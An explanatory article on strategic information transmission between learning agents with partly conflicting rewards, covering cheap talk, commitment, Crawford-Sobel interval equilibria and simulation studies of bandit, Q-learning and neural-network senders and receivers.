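# Joint reward between two learning agents with partly conflicting goals, and the role of the receiver's own information

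## One agent knows, the other acts, and their rewards differ

In a sender-receiver problem, the sender observes the state of the world but can only send messages to the receiver, who sees less and chooses the action. The receiver can use or ignore the messages, and its action determines both agents' rewards, which usually differ. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) modelled a better-informed sender whose possibly noisy signal guides the receiver's choice, and economists have built on that model ever since.

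More recent work replaces the economists' perfectly rational players with learning programs. Each agent starts without knowing which messages or responses are good and adjusts its behaviour to raise its own cumulative reward. Learning may raise the agents' joint reward, merely shift reward from one to the other, or lead the receiver to ignore the messages. The outcome depends on how far their rewards conflict and, less obviously, on how much the receiver can observe for itself.

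*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) motivates its model with online marketplaces. A platform can see demand across the whole market because it pools data, but each seller, who sees much less, decides what to stock and what price to set. The platform earns commissions and also cares about the volume and variety of trade, so the product it most wants a seller to carry may not be the one that earns that seller the most. If the platform shares nothing, the seller has to guess and both may lose sales, but if it shares everything, the seller will use what it learns for its own benefit. The platform therefore has reason to disclose selectively, and perhaps to charge for its recommendations.

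### States, policies and cumulative reward

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, the agent receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions given what it knows, and the rule may include some randomness. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

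G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, an agent with γ = 0.99 values a reward of 1 at 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and at 0.84 if it arrives after 17. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic, meaning that it values only the next reward. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

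Often the agent does not see the state, only an observation that may be partial or noisy. An agent in a maze may see only the stretch of corridor in front of it, and places that require different moves may look the same. The receiver is in this position. In Sreenivas and Larson's model, its policy maps its own local observation and the sender's message to an action. The sender also has a reward function, but it depends on the state and the *receiver's* action, so the sender can earn more only by changing what the receiver does.

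Neither agent can do well alone. The sender cannot act in the world. The receiver can always act on its own observations, and the reward it earns that way is its outside option. But it will often choose badly because it lacks facts that the sender has.

### Learning by trial and error

Three families of learning method recur in the experiments on this problem.

The simplest learning method is the bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, whose average payoffs it does not know. It keeps a running estimate for each arm and usually picks the arm with the best estimate, but sometimes tries another in case its estimates are wrong. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees relevant information before it picks. For example, a website might choose an advert to suit the page a visitor is reading. For a sender, each arm can be an entire rule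 for sending messages.

Q-learning handles tasks in which an action also changes what happens later. The agent estimates Q(s, a), the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. *Reinforcement Learning and Bandits for Speech and Language Processing* (2022) calls this a value-based method. Policy-based methods search for a good policy directly, without a table of values. Policy gradient methods, the usual kind, adjust the policy's parameters in small steps to make well-rewarded actions more likely. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes one of them, REINFORCE, as increasing the weight on actions that brought a positive reward and decreasing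 it otherwise.

All of these methods suit a single agent in an environment whose rules don't change. When two agents learn together, each treats the other as part of its environment, and that part keeps changing. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) states that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem if the other agents' policies are frozen, but not if they are learning at the same time. The sender's best message depends on how the receiver currently reacts to messages, and the receiver's best reaction depends on what the sender's messages currently mean.

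### Joint gain and mutual gain

Joint reward is the sum of the two agents' cumulative rewards. Messages produce a joint gain when this sum is higher than it would be if the receiver acted without them. They produce a mutual gain when each agent does better than it would without messages. Mutual gain is stricter, because joint reward can rise even when one agent loses, as long as the other gains more.

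In a small example, the receiver may open one of three closed boxes. One box gives the receiver a reward of 1 and the sender 0, another gives the receiver 0 and the sender 1, and the third gives each of them 0.8. Both agents know these rewards, but only the sender knows which box is which.

| Box the receiver opens | Receiver | Sender | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
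| The receiver's favourite | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| The sender's favourite | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The compromise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

If the sender tells the receiver everything, the joint reward falls from the 1.2 of a blind choice to 1.0, because the receiver opens its own favourite box, gaining 0.4 while the sender loses 0.6. The pair does best with the compromise box, which is neither agent's first choice but gives each 0.2 more than a blind choice. To get the receiver to open it, the sender has to reveal where that box is and say nothing about the other two.

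Adding the two agents' rewards assumes that they come in comparable units, but the agents' behaviour does not determine those units. If we double every payoff to the receiver, the receiver will make exactly the same choices as before. Yet full disclosure now gives a joint reward of 2.0 against 1.8 for a blind choice, so a joint loss has become a joint gain. Mutual gain does not depend on the units, so it is worth checking whenever a study reports a total.

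### Measuring the conflict

The agents in the box example are partially misaligned, meaning their reward functions differ but are not exact opposites. There are two common ways to measure how misaligned they are.

The bias b fits problems in which actions lie along a line. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a worker whose true ability is t and who would most like her employer to believe that it is t + b. She wants to exaggerate only somewhat, because extreme exaggeration would put her in a job she cannot handle. In the usual mathematical version, the receiver picks a number y and has loss (y − t)², while the sender has loss (y − t − b)². The receiver wants y = t and the sender wants y = t + b, so b is the distance between their targets.

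The jointly best action in this model is again a compromise. The joint loss is smallest at y = t + b/2, halfway between the targets, where it equals b²/2, compared with b² at either agent's own target. Suppose t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A receiver with no other information picks ½ and loses 1/12 on average, while the sender loses 1/12 + b². A receiver that knows t picks y = t, and the losses fall to 0 and b². Full disclosure therefore makes each agent better off by 1/12, however large the bias, whereas in the box example it lowers the total and leaves the sender with nothing. To distinguish the two cases, we need to know both how much the agents' goals conflict and whether the receiver's mistakes hurt the sender too, as they do on the line, or tend to help it, as they do with the boxes.

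The other measure is the misalignment angle θ, which suits problems where outcomes differ in kind. Each agent has a vector listing what it earns from each kind of outcome, and θ is the angle between the two vectors. In the gridworld study by Sreenivas and Larson, for instance, the receiver can collect apples and diamonds. It earns 1 for an apple and 0 for a diamond, so its vector is (1, 0), and the sender's is (cos θ, sin θ). At 0° both agents care only about apples. At 60° the sender earns 0.5 from an apple and about 0.87 from a diamond. At 90° it earns nothing from apples and 1 from diamonds, so it is more indifferent than opposed to the receiver's goal, although the agents still compete for the receiver's time. At 180° the sender loses 1 for every apple the receiver collects.

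Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use a more careful version of the angle. Their vectors have an entry for every state-action pair, and they first project the vectors to remove any part of the reward that no policy could affect. The resulting angle is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

The projection can change θ a great deal. In the box example, the raw vectors (1, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0.8) are 67° apart and look mildly aligned. Subtracting each agent's average payoff of 0.6 leaves their rankings of the boxes unchanged but widens the angle to 142°. The second angle is arguably fairer, since the agents rank the three boxes in exactly opposite orders. A given θ therefore means little unless the reader knows which vectors it compares. Even a wide angle does not rule out mutual gain, because the compromise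 box gives each agent a higher payoff than a blind choice would.

### Cheap talk and commitment

How much a sender can achieve also depends on whether it can commit to what it says. Farrell (1987) defined cheap talk in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Sending a message does not itself lower the sender's reward, the message does not oblige the sender to do anything, and the receiver cannot check it.

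Such talk can still inform the listener. Farrell and Rabin point out that messages affect payoffs through the listener's response, so a sender with similar interests has no reason to mislead. A worker who would be bored in an easy job if her ability is high, and overwhelmed in a hard job if it is low, will tell her employer the truth about her ability because a wrong placement hurts her too. If she wants the better-paid hard job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim that her ability is high.

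Even when honest communication would benefit both agents, there is always another stable outcome, called babbling, in which the sender sends noise and the receiver ignores it. The receiver can learn nothing from noise, and the sender has no reason to send anything else if its messages will be ignored. Babbling is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that babbling is the only equilibrium in some games, for example when the two players' interests are exactly opposed or when the sender wants the same action in every state.

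Commitment removes much of the difficulty. A signalling policy is the sender's rule for choosing a message in each state, possibly at random. Under commitment, the sender announces this rule before seeing the state and then has to follow it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) observe in *Bayesian Persuasion* that the announced rule establishes what each message means, so babbling cannot arise from a failure to agree on a language. They argue that this strong assumption is a fair approximation in a number of real settings, such as when a school adopts a coarse grading policy before it knows how its students will do, or when a drug company must register a trial's design before gathering data.

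In the box example, both agents would get 0.8 if the sender were bound to point to the compromise box, because the receiver could then rely on the advice. Suppose instead that the sender only promises to do this, as cheap talk. If the receiver believed the promise and opened whichever box the sender pointed to, the sender could get 1 instead of 0.8 by pointing to its own favourite. A receiver that foresees this has no reason to follow the advice.

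A sender that maximises its own reward would instead commit to pointing to the compromise three times in four and to its own favourite one time in four, without revealing which is which. The receiver then earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 by following the advice. This equals its outside option, so it just satisfies the obedience constraint, which requires that following advice be at least as good for the receiver as ignoring it. If the sender pointed to its own favourite any more often, the receiver would do better to ignore the advice. The sender earns 0.85. Joint reward rises from 1.2 to 1.45, and the entire increase goes to the sender.

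Sreenivas and Larson also assume commitment, but their sender has a narrower choice of policies. Before each episode it fixes a commitment probability p. With probability p it recommends the action that is best for the receiver, and otherwise the action that is best for itself. They use a single number partly to keep the learning problem manageable, and they assume that the sender can already work out both agents' best policies. In the box example, a receiver that follows this advice earns p on average and the sender earns 1 − p, so the joint reward is 1.0 for every value of p, which is less than the pair would earn if the receiver chose blindly. The sender never recommends the compromise box because it is neither agent's favourite. In a longer task, mixing the two agents' favourite actions may still be far better than acting without information. But if the best policy for the pair is not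 such a mixture, this kind of sender cannot learn it.

### What decides whether the pair gains

The worker who wants to exaggerate a little and the worker who wants the hard job regardless suggest that how well agents can communicate depends on how much their rewards conflict. For cheap talk on a line, one can calculate exactly how the messages become coarser as b grows. A related question is whether useful communication requires commitment, or whether agents that meet repeatedly can learn to communicate usefully without it.

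Giving the receiver better information of its own can lower the pair's joint reward. Suppose the receiver in the box example can recognise by sight the box that gives it no reward. Acting alone, it now chooses between the other two and earns 0.9 on average, up from 0.6. But the one message that served both agents no longer works. If the sender points to the compromise, the receiver can infer that the remaining box is its favourite and opens that one, so the pair earns 1.0 instead of 1.6. In other problems, better information may raise the joint reward, because a receiver that can earn more alone will not follow advice that mostly serves the sender.

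Finally, Sreenivas and Larson study linear contracts, under which the receiver pays the sender a fixed fraction c of its reward in return for advice. The payment itself does not change joint reward, since it only moves reward from one agent to the other. The contract can raise joint reward only by giving the sender a stake in the receiver's success, so that different advice becomes worth giving.

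## Cheap talk between agents with a known bias

Crawford and Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. In the standard version of their model, the state t lies between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal t, the sender wants it to equal t + b, and each agent's loss is the squared distance from its target. Both agents know the bias b. The receiver observes only the message, so its outside option is to choose ½ blindly, with an average loss of about 0.083.

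### Why the sender exaggerates

If the receiver believed every report, the sender would report t + b and get the action it wants. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who always favours lower interest rates. The adviser tells the central bank that inflation is not a problem instead of admitting this preference.

The receiver cannot solve the problem by correcting for the bias b. If it subtracts b from each report, the sender does best to add 2b, and if it subtracts 2b, the sender adds 3b. Exact reports are therefore unstable whenever b is above zero.

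Vague reports can be stable. Suppose the receiver responds to only two messages, "low" and "high". A sender that could report any number would exaggerate by exactly its bias, b. With two messages, it can exaggerate only by moving the receiver from the low action to the high one. In many states that overshoots the sender's own target, and the sender does better to tell the truth.

### Why only intervals survive

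For any two actions y₁ < y₂ that the receiver chooses in equilibrium, the sender prefers y₂ whenever its target, t + b, is above their midpoint. The sender's preference therefore switches at a single state, so the states that lead to each action form an unbroken interval. The receiver can learn from a message only which interval the state is in.

The two actions must also be at least 2b apart. At the switching state t*, the sender's target t* + b is halfway between y₁ and y₂. The receiver's best action is the average of the states that could have produced the message, and for y₁ all of those states are at or below t*. So y₁ is at least b below the midpoint, and y₂ is the same distance above it. Only a limited number of actions that far apart fit between 0 and 1.

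The same reasoning fixes the lengths of the intervals. The receiver responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. Suppose an interval of length L lies just below one of length L′. When the state is at the boundary between them, the sender's target is b higher and must be equally far from the two midpoints. So L/2 + b = L′/2 − b, which gives L′ = L + 4b, and each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. High claims have to be vaguer than low ones because the sender is always tempted to exaggerate.

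If the lowest interval has length w, then N intervals have a total length of Nw + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. At b = ¼, two intervals would require w = 0, so babbling is the only equilibrium when b ≥ ¼.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Lengths, lowest first | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
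| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 rising to 0.26 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.061 | 0.101 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 |

According to the general theorem in lecture slides from Columbia University, an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals up to the maximum. At b = 0.05 the agents might therefore use one, two or three intervals. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

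### A bias of 0.1

With b = 0.1, the finest equilibrium has two intervals, which meet at 0.3. The receiver picks 0.15 when it hears "low" and 0.65 when it hears "high". A sender that observes 0.3 wants the receiver to pick 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the messages. It prefers "low" just below 0.3 and "high" just above.

The receiver's expected loss falls from 0.083 under babbling to 0.031, and the sender's falls from 0.093 to 0.041. Both gain about 0.053 because the receiver always chooses the average of the states that could have produced the message. Its errors therefore average to zero, and the sender's expected loss is the receiver's plus b². As long as the receiver interprets messages correctly and has no other information, any message that helps it helps the sender equally, so information in this model can't move reward from one agent to the other.

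For the same reason, both agents prefer the finest equilibrium before the sender sees the state, but afterwards the sender may prefer a coarser one. In state 0.4, for example, the sender wants the receiver to pick 0.5. The receiver does so in the babbling equilibrium but picks 0.65 in the two-interval equilibrium.

Full honesty would reduce the receiver's loss to 0 and the sender's to 0.01. The sender's freedom to exaggerate therefore raises its own average loss by about 0.031, and both agents would gain if the sender could commit to telling the truth.

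### Two learners that settle down

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) asked whether simple learning programs would reach the same outcomes as Crawford and Sobel's rational agents. When they first circulated the work in 2023, most studies of artificial agents with conflicting interests had reported that communication failed. One experiment with neural networks was an exception.

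Condorelli and Furlan's game has six evenly spaced states from 0 to 1, six messages and eleven possible actions. Both agents are contextual bandits. The sender learns the value of each message in each state, and the receiver learns the value of each action after each message. After every round, each agent moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it just received, and both experiment less as the rounds go by. Neither agent remembers earlier rounds, because Condorelli and Furlan wanted to model a large population whose members meet anonymously. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

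With only six states, the best equilibrium changes in steps as the bias grows:

| Bias | Best grouping of the six states, lowest first | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Each state has its own message | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 1, 2 and 3 states | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 2 and 4 states | 0.037 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1 and 5 states | 0.067 |
| Above 0.3 | All six together (babbling) | 0.117 |

Full honesty is possible at low biases because the sender can't exaggerate by less than one step of 0.2. If its bias is below 0.1, claiming the next state up would miss its target by more than reporting the true state would.

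All the simulations in the main experiment converged, usually within a million rounds. Most ended in an equilibrium, and in the rest neither agent could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by changing its behaviour. Condorelli and Furlan found that the messages revealed steadily less about the state as the bias rose. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the best equilibrium or the second best, which is the next row down in the table.

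The agents tend to drop to the second best when the sender is close to indifferent between two messages. At a bias just under 0.15, for example, a sender in state 0 wants an action just under 0.15. Telling the truth gets it an action of 0, and sending the next message up gets it an action of 0.3. These are almost equally good for the sender, so a little noise during learning can change which message it sends. Each agent then loses a further 0.02 on average.

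At lower biases the learners fell further short of the best equilibrium. They used fully honest messages only when the bias was almost zero. By a bias of about 0.05 they had moved to the grouping of 1, 2 and 3 states, although full honesty remains an equilibrium up to 0.1 and both agents would be better off with it. Reducing experimentation more slowly brought the results closer to the best equilibrium.

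Vocabulary size made little difference unless it was too small. With nine messages for six states, the sender learned not to use the surplus messages. With only three, the pair tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow. Condorelli and Furlan also note that human subjects in similar experiments reveal more than the most informative equilibrium predicts, so these learners are a poor model of people.

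### A learning sender and a receiver that keeps up

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, kept the learning sender but replaced the learning receiver with one that always knows the sender's current policy. Their example is a rental platform such as Airbnb, whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts. A host can learn how the algorithm currently behaves, but there are too many hosts for any one of them to influence how it learns. In each round the receiver therefore picks the average of the states that could have produced the message and does not try to train the sender.

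The sender is a Q-learner. Each state is drawn independently of the last, so the sender has no need to plan ahead and only estimates the immediate reward from each message in each state. There are 21 states and 21 messages. The sender experiments often at first and less over time, but unlike Condorelli and Furlan's learners, it never stops. In the simulations, it continues to pick a message at random about once in a thousand rounds.

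#### With no bias, babbling breaks down

Suppose first that b = 0 and the sender is babbling, so that every message is equally likely in every state and the receiver always picks ½. By chance, the sender begins to use one message slightly more often in a high state. The receiver, which knows the policy, responds to that message with an action slightly above ½. This suits the sender in high states, so it learns to send the message more often there and to avoid it in low states. The receiver's response rises further, and the message becomes informative about the state.

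Calvano and colleagues prove that this process eliminates every outcome in which the sender conveys little information. They measure welfare on a scale where babbling scores 0 and full honesty scores 1. With 21 states, every stable outcome scores at least 0.98, and this lower bound approaches 1 as the number of states grows.

The guarantee comes from three properties that every stable outcome must have. States that share a message must form a group of adjacent states, the middle state must have a message of its own, and neighbouring groups can differ in size by at most one state. The groups can therefore grow only slowly towards the ends of the range. In the worst case with 21 states, the groups on each side of the middle state contain 1, 2, 3 and 4 states.

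In 1,000 simulations that began with babbling, welfare ended between 0.980 and 0.995. In another 1,000 that began with full honesty, it ended between 0.985 and 0.997. No run finished with full honesty, even though the agents had identical goals.

#### Exploration gets in the way of honesty

The obstacle is the sender's own experimentation. Suppose the sender experiments by picking a random message one time in ten and is honest otherwise. When the receiver hears the message for state 0.1, there is a 10% chance that the message is random and carries no information about the state. The receiver therefore picks 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. The message for state 0.05 would lead it to pick 0.095, which is closer to 0.1, so a sender in state 0.1 does better by claiming that the state is 0.05.

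The same happens throughout the outer parts of the range, where the sender learns to make extreme claims to offset the receiver's caution. In the most extreme states, it has no stronger claim to make, so it sends the same message for several of them.

With 21 states, an exploration rate of one in a thousand is far too low to produce these groups. They form earlier, while the sender is still experimenting heavily. Once formed, they are an equilibrium, so the sender can stay stuck in them after it has mostly stopped experimenting. When Calvano and colleagues reduced experimentation very slowly, the sender nearly always escaped the groups and became fully honest.

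#### With a bias, the messages never settle

Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium is stable once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 with 21 states), so the sender's policy keeps changing indefinitely. The proof has no upper limit on the bias, so it applies even above ¼, where babbling is the only equilibrium of the original model.

They simulated biases of 0.1 and 0.2 and found a regular pattern, which they compare to an escalator. The highest states form one or more stable groups that share a message. Below them, the sender almost has a separate message for each state, but the meanings keep shifting. In each of these lower states, the sender does better with the message of a slightly higher state, so it gradually switches to that message. The receiver then lowers its response to the message, and the sender in the higher state switches to a higher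 one in turn.

Eventually the sender stops using the message that once stood for the lowest state, except when experimenting. The receiver then learns nothing from that message and responds to it with an action close to ½. In states near the middle, the sender prefers this response and starts sending the message, which gives it a new meaning, and the cycle continues.

These shifting messages are highly informative. At both levels of bias, the sender and the receiver each did better on average than in the best equilibrium with fixed policies. Their gains are again equal because the receiver still responds to each message by picking the average of the states in which that message is sent.

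Noise can improve cheap talk, so random experimentation might seem to explain this. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies a channel that sometimes replaces the sender's message with a random one. In its construction, the sender uses nearly all available messages to mean "low", so almost every error looks like a "low" message. The receiver raises its response to "low" to allow for errors, which gives the sender less reason to claim "high". The intervals become more equal in length, and the information this adds can outweigh the information lost to errors.

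But the benefit of noise is limited. Blume and colleagues show that the right amount of noise achieves the best equilibrium result possible with any communication device. On the continuous line, the receiver's loss is then b(1 − b)/3. At b = 0.1, this is 0.030, hardly better than the 0.031 without noise. At b = 0.2, it is 0.053, compared with 0.061 without noise.

The more likely explanation is the delay in the sender's learning. In an equilibrium, the sender must have nothing to gain from switching messages in any state, and that requirement forces the intervals to be so coarse. In the cycles, the sender could always gain by switching in some state, but takes time to discover this. Meanwhile, the receiver interprets the current messages correctly and benefits from their detail.

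Calvano and colleagues conclude that a platform could do better by letting a learning algorithm make its recommendations than by calculating the best equilibrium. The advantage depends on how the algorithm learns and on whether receivers keep up with the changing meanings of its messages. Reducing experimentation very slowly leads to full honesty when there is no bias, but it eventually lowers the sender's payoff when there is one, so a designer who is unsure about the bias faces a trade-off. The results still hold if the receiver has to learn, provided it learns faster than the sender. If it learns more slowly, Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication may become less informative or collapse into babbling.

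### Why one pair settles and the other cycles

The two studies use the same kind of game and similar learning rules for the sender, but one finds that play settles and the other proves that it can't. The results probably differ because of what happens to unused messages.

When several states share a message, the sender has more messages than it needs and can use several of them interchangeably for the same group of states. If the receiver follows the sender's policy closely, this is unstable for the same reason that babbling is. When the sender uses one message slightly more often in the higher states of the group, the receiver's response to that message rises, which makes the message still more attractive in those states.

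Alternatively, the sender can leave the surplus messages unused. In the model of Calvano and colleagues, the sender still sends these messages occasionally as experiments, and the receiver always responds to them with about ½. The sender wants that response when the state is near ½ − b, so it starts to send one of the surplus messages in those states, and the equilibrium breaks down.

In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the receiver learns its responses by trial and error, and experimentation declines to zero. Once the sender stops using a message, the receiver can no longer revise its response to it, and the sender no longer tests whether that response has become useful. This happened in their runs with nine messages, where the receiver's responses to the surplus messages gave the sender no reason to return to them.

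Their learners may therefore settle partly because they stop looking for improvements. Neither study tested this directly by adding permanent experimentation to a pair of equally fast learners, or by letting experimentation die out with a receiver that keeps up with the sender. The studies also differ in the number of states, which changes the largest bias at which full honesty is an equilibrium. A bias of 0.1 is just low enough with six states, but it is four times the limit with 21.

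### Whether coarse messages are the correct answer

Garrido-Merchán argues from Crawford and Sobel's formula that if two learning agents with partly conflicting rewards develop only a coarse set of messages, this is "the correct answer rather than an optimisation artefact". He says that no architecture can exceed the maximum number of intervals, and that an informative protocol which is not an equilibrium "will not survive training".

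Condorelli and Furlan's results support part of this. Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, some coarseness is unavoidable in equilibrium, and the learners often did as well as an equilibrium allows. But when they reached only the second-best equilibrium, their messages were coarser than necessary, a failure of learning that hurt both agents. The same was true at biases between about 0.05 and 0.1, where full honesty was available and stable. More experimentation reduced these shortfalls, so the conflict of interest alone did not determine how much the agents could communicate. Calvano and colleagues found a milder shortfall with no conflict at all, where the agents lost up to 2% of the possible welfare because of the sender's early experimentation.

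Their results with a bias contradict the claim of a hard limit. No single protocol survives training in their model, but each is replaced by another that is about as informative, and on average both agents earn more than they would in the best equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel's formula limits what agents can communicate once each is doing the best it can against the other's fixed policy, so it does not apply to agents that are still learning, and some agents may never stop learning.

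Coarse messages in a trained pair of agents could therefore reflect a real conflict of interest or a problem with training. To tell which, a developer would need to compare the messages with those in the best equilibrium for the agents' actual rewards. Finding that equilibrium takes a few lines of arithmetic when the states lie on a line and the bias is constant, but it may be infeasible in general. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that with arbitrary rewards and finitely many states and actions, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling does, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

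## How learned communication weakens as conflict grows

In early experiments with neural networks, agents with separate rewards often failed to communicate at all, and it was unclear whether the conflict of interest or the training was the cause. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, attributed the failure to the conflict. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, then varied the degree of conflict in steps and found that communication weakened gradually as the conflict grew.

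### Selfish negotiators that left a channel unused

Cao and colleagues trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own private value for each type of item. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. Each agent has private information that the pair needs to find a good division, but both agents talk and act, so this is not a pure sender-receiver problem.

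In one version, the agents could not see each other's proposals and could only exchange strings of arbitrary symbols, a form of cheap talk. Selfish agents, each trained on its own reward, earned 75% of the highest possible joint reward with the symbols and 77% with no channel. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards earned 99% with the symbols and 95% without.

The selfish agents' messages mostly repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues also trained a separate program to guess the second agent's private values from the messages. It was right 81% of the time when the agents shared their rewards but only 25% when they were selfish, barely better than the 20% expected by chance.

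Selfish agents did better when they could see each other's proposals, which are binding once accepted. With both proposals and symbols visible, they earned 87%. So they could negotiate but did not use cheap talk, and Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They cited Crawford and Sobel for the view that communication should stop once interests diverge by a finite amount. On the line, however, two distinct messages survive until the bias reaches ¼. The experiment also compared only fully shared rewards with fully separate ones, so it did not test partly shared rewards.

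### Two targets on a circle

Noukhovitch and colleagues designed a game in which they could set the conflict to any level. The sender has a target at a random point on a circle, and the receiver's target is b degrees further round. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. At b = 0° the agents have the same target, and at 180° any reduction in one agent's loss increases the other's by the same amount.

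A receiver that learns nothing from the symbol misses each target by 90° on average, so the two losses sum to 180°. The lowest possible sum is b, so the available joint gain is 180° − b. The pair reaches this minimum whenever the receiver picks a point on the shorter arc between the targets, and the choice of point only decides how the agents divide the loss. In the earlier model, which used squared losses, the halfway point was best for the pair.

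| Bias b | Available joint gain | Sender's gain if the receiver hits its own target | Each agent's gain at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 180° | 90° | 90° |
| 30° | 150° | 60° | 75° |
| 60° | 120° | 30° | 60° |
| 90° | 90° | 0° | 45° |
| 120° | 60° | −30° | 30° |
| 150° | 30° | −60° | 15° |
| 180° | 0° | −90° | 0° |

Both agents were small neural networks with two hidden layers, and each learned only from its own loss. The sender used REINFORCE, while the receiver could follow the slope of its loss directly because the loss changes smoothly with the point it picks. For each of the seven biases in the table, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of training settings, such as learning rates and vocabulary size, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They reported the combination with the lowest total loss, so their results show the best this kind of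 training achieved rather than its typical performance.

The total loss rose with the bias, so the joint gain shrank. At biases of 30°, 60° and 90°, the agents still did better than they would have without communicating. At 120° the joint gain was negligible, although a gain of 60° was still possible. Even with identical targets, the agents fell somewhat short of a perfect score, which Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute to the limited set of symbols and unstable training.

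#### Why the gains disappear

Crawford and Sobel's result that communication stops beyond a certain bias concerns equilibria on a line, so it does not carry over directly to the circle, although the failure at 120° has been read as confirming it. On the line, each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the bias. On the circle, the intervals would have to keep growing by the same amount all the way round and still join up with the first one, which is impossible for any bias above zero. If the receiver has one fixed response to each symbol, as it does here, the circular game therefore has no informative equilibrium at either 30° or 120°.

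The gains at lower biases must then have come from agents that kept adjusting to each other, much as in the cycles that Calvano and colleagues found on the line. This fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' remark that their agents generally did not converge to one policy.

A more likely reason for the failure at 120° is that accurate information starts to hurt the sender once the bias passes 90°. Below 90°, the sender gains even if the receiver uses everything it learns to hit its own target, but above 90° the sender gains only if the receiver stops short of that target. The receiver might stop short for a while if each network keeps reacting to the other's latest change, but it has no lasting reason to. The experiment tested biases 30° apart, so the gains could have ended anywhere between 90° and 120°.

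### When the total improves and the sender loses

Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiment with numbers in place of symbols. The sender learned the centre and spread of a bell curve and drew its message from that curve. The total loss was better than with symbols and seemed to show excellent communication even at high biases.

At 120° and 150°, the receiver came close to its own target, and the sender's loss was usually close to b. At 120°, the pair therefore captured nearly all of the available joint gain of 60°, but compared with silence, the receiver gained about 90° and the sender lost about 30°. The receiver could work out the target from the sender's messages, even though the sender would have been better off hiding it.

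Following earlier work on animal signals, Noukhovitch and colleagues call an exchange communication only if both agents benefit from it. If one agent extracts information at the other's expense, they call it manipulation. Here the receiver exploited the sender, although "manipulation" usually suggests a sender that deceives a receiver. Joint reward alone does not show whether both agents benefited, so it cannot be used to distinguish communication from manipulation.

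The manipulation was partly a product of the training method. In a variant, the sender learned the logarithm of the bell curve's spread instead of the spread itself, which changes only how easily it learns. The agents then divided the losses fairly evenly, even at 120°, and their total also improved. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the original sender did badly because it was difficult to optimise. The variant also shows that 120° is not a fixed limit on mutual gain between learning agents, since both gained there when the sender was better trained.

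#### A metric that favours even splits

Training runs differ widely in how they divide the losses, and a researcher who picks the run with the lowest total may pick a manipulative one. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore propose choosing the run with the lowest sum of *squared* losses. The agents still train on their own ordinary losses. At b = 120°, the two measures compare as follows:

| Outcome at b = 120° | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
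|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway point | 60° | 60° | 120° | 7,200 |
| Receiver's target | 0° | 120° | 120° | 14,400 |
| Silence | 90° | 90° | 180° | 16,200 |

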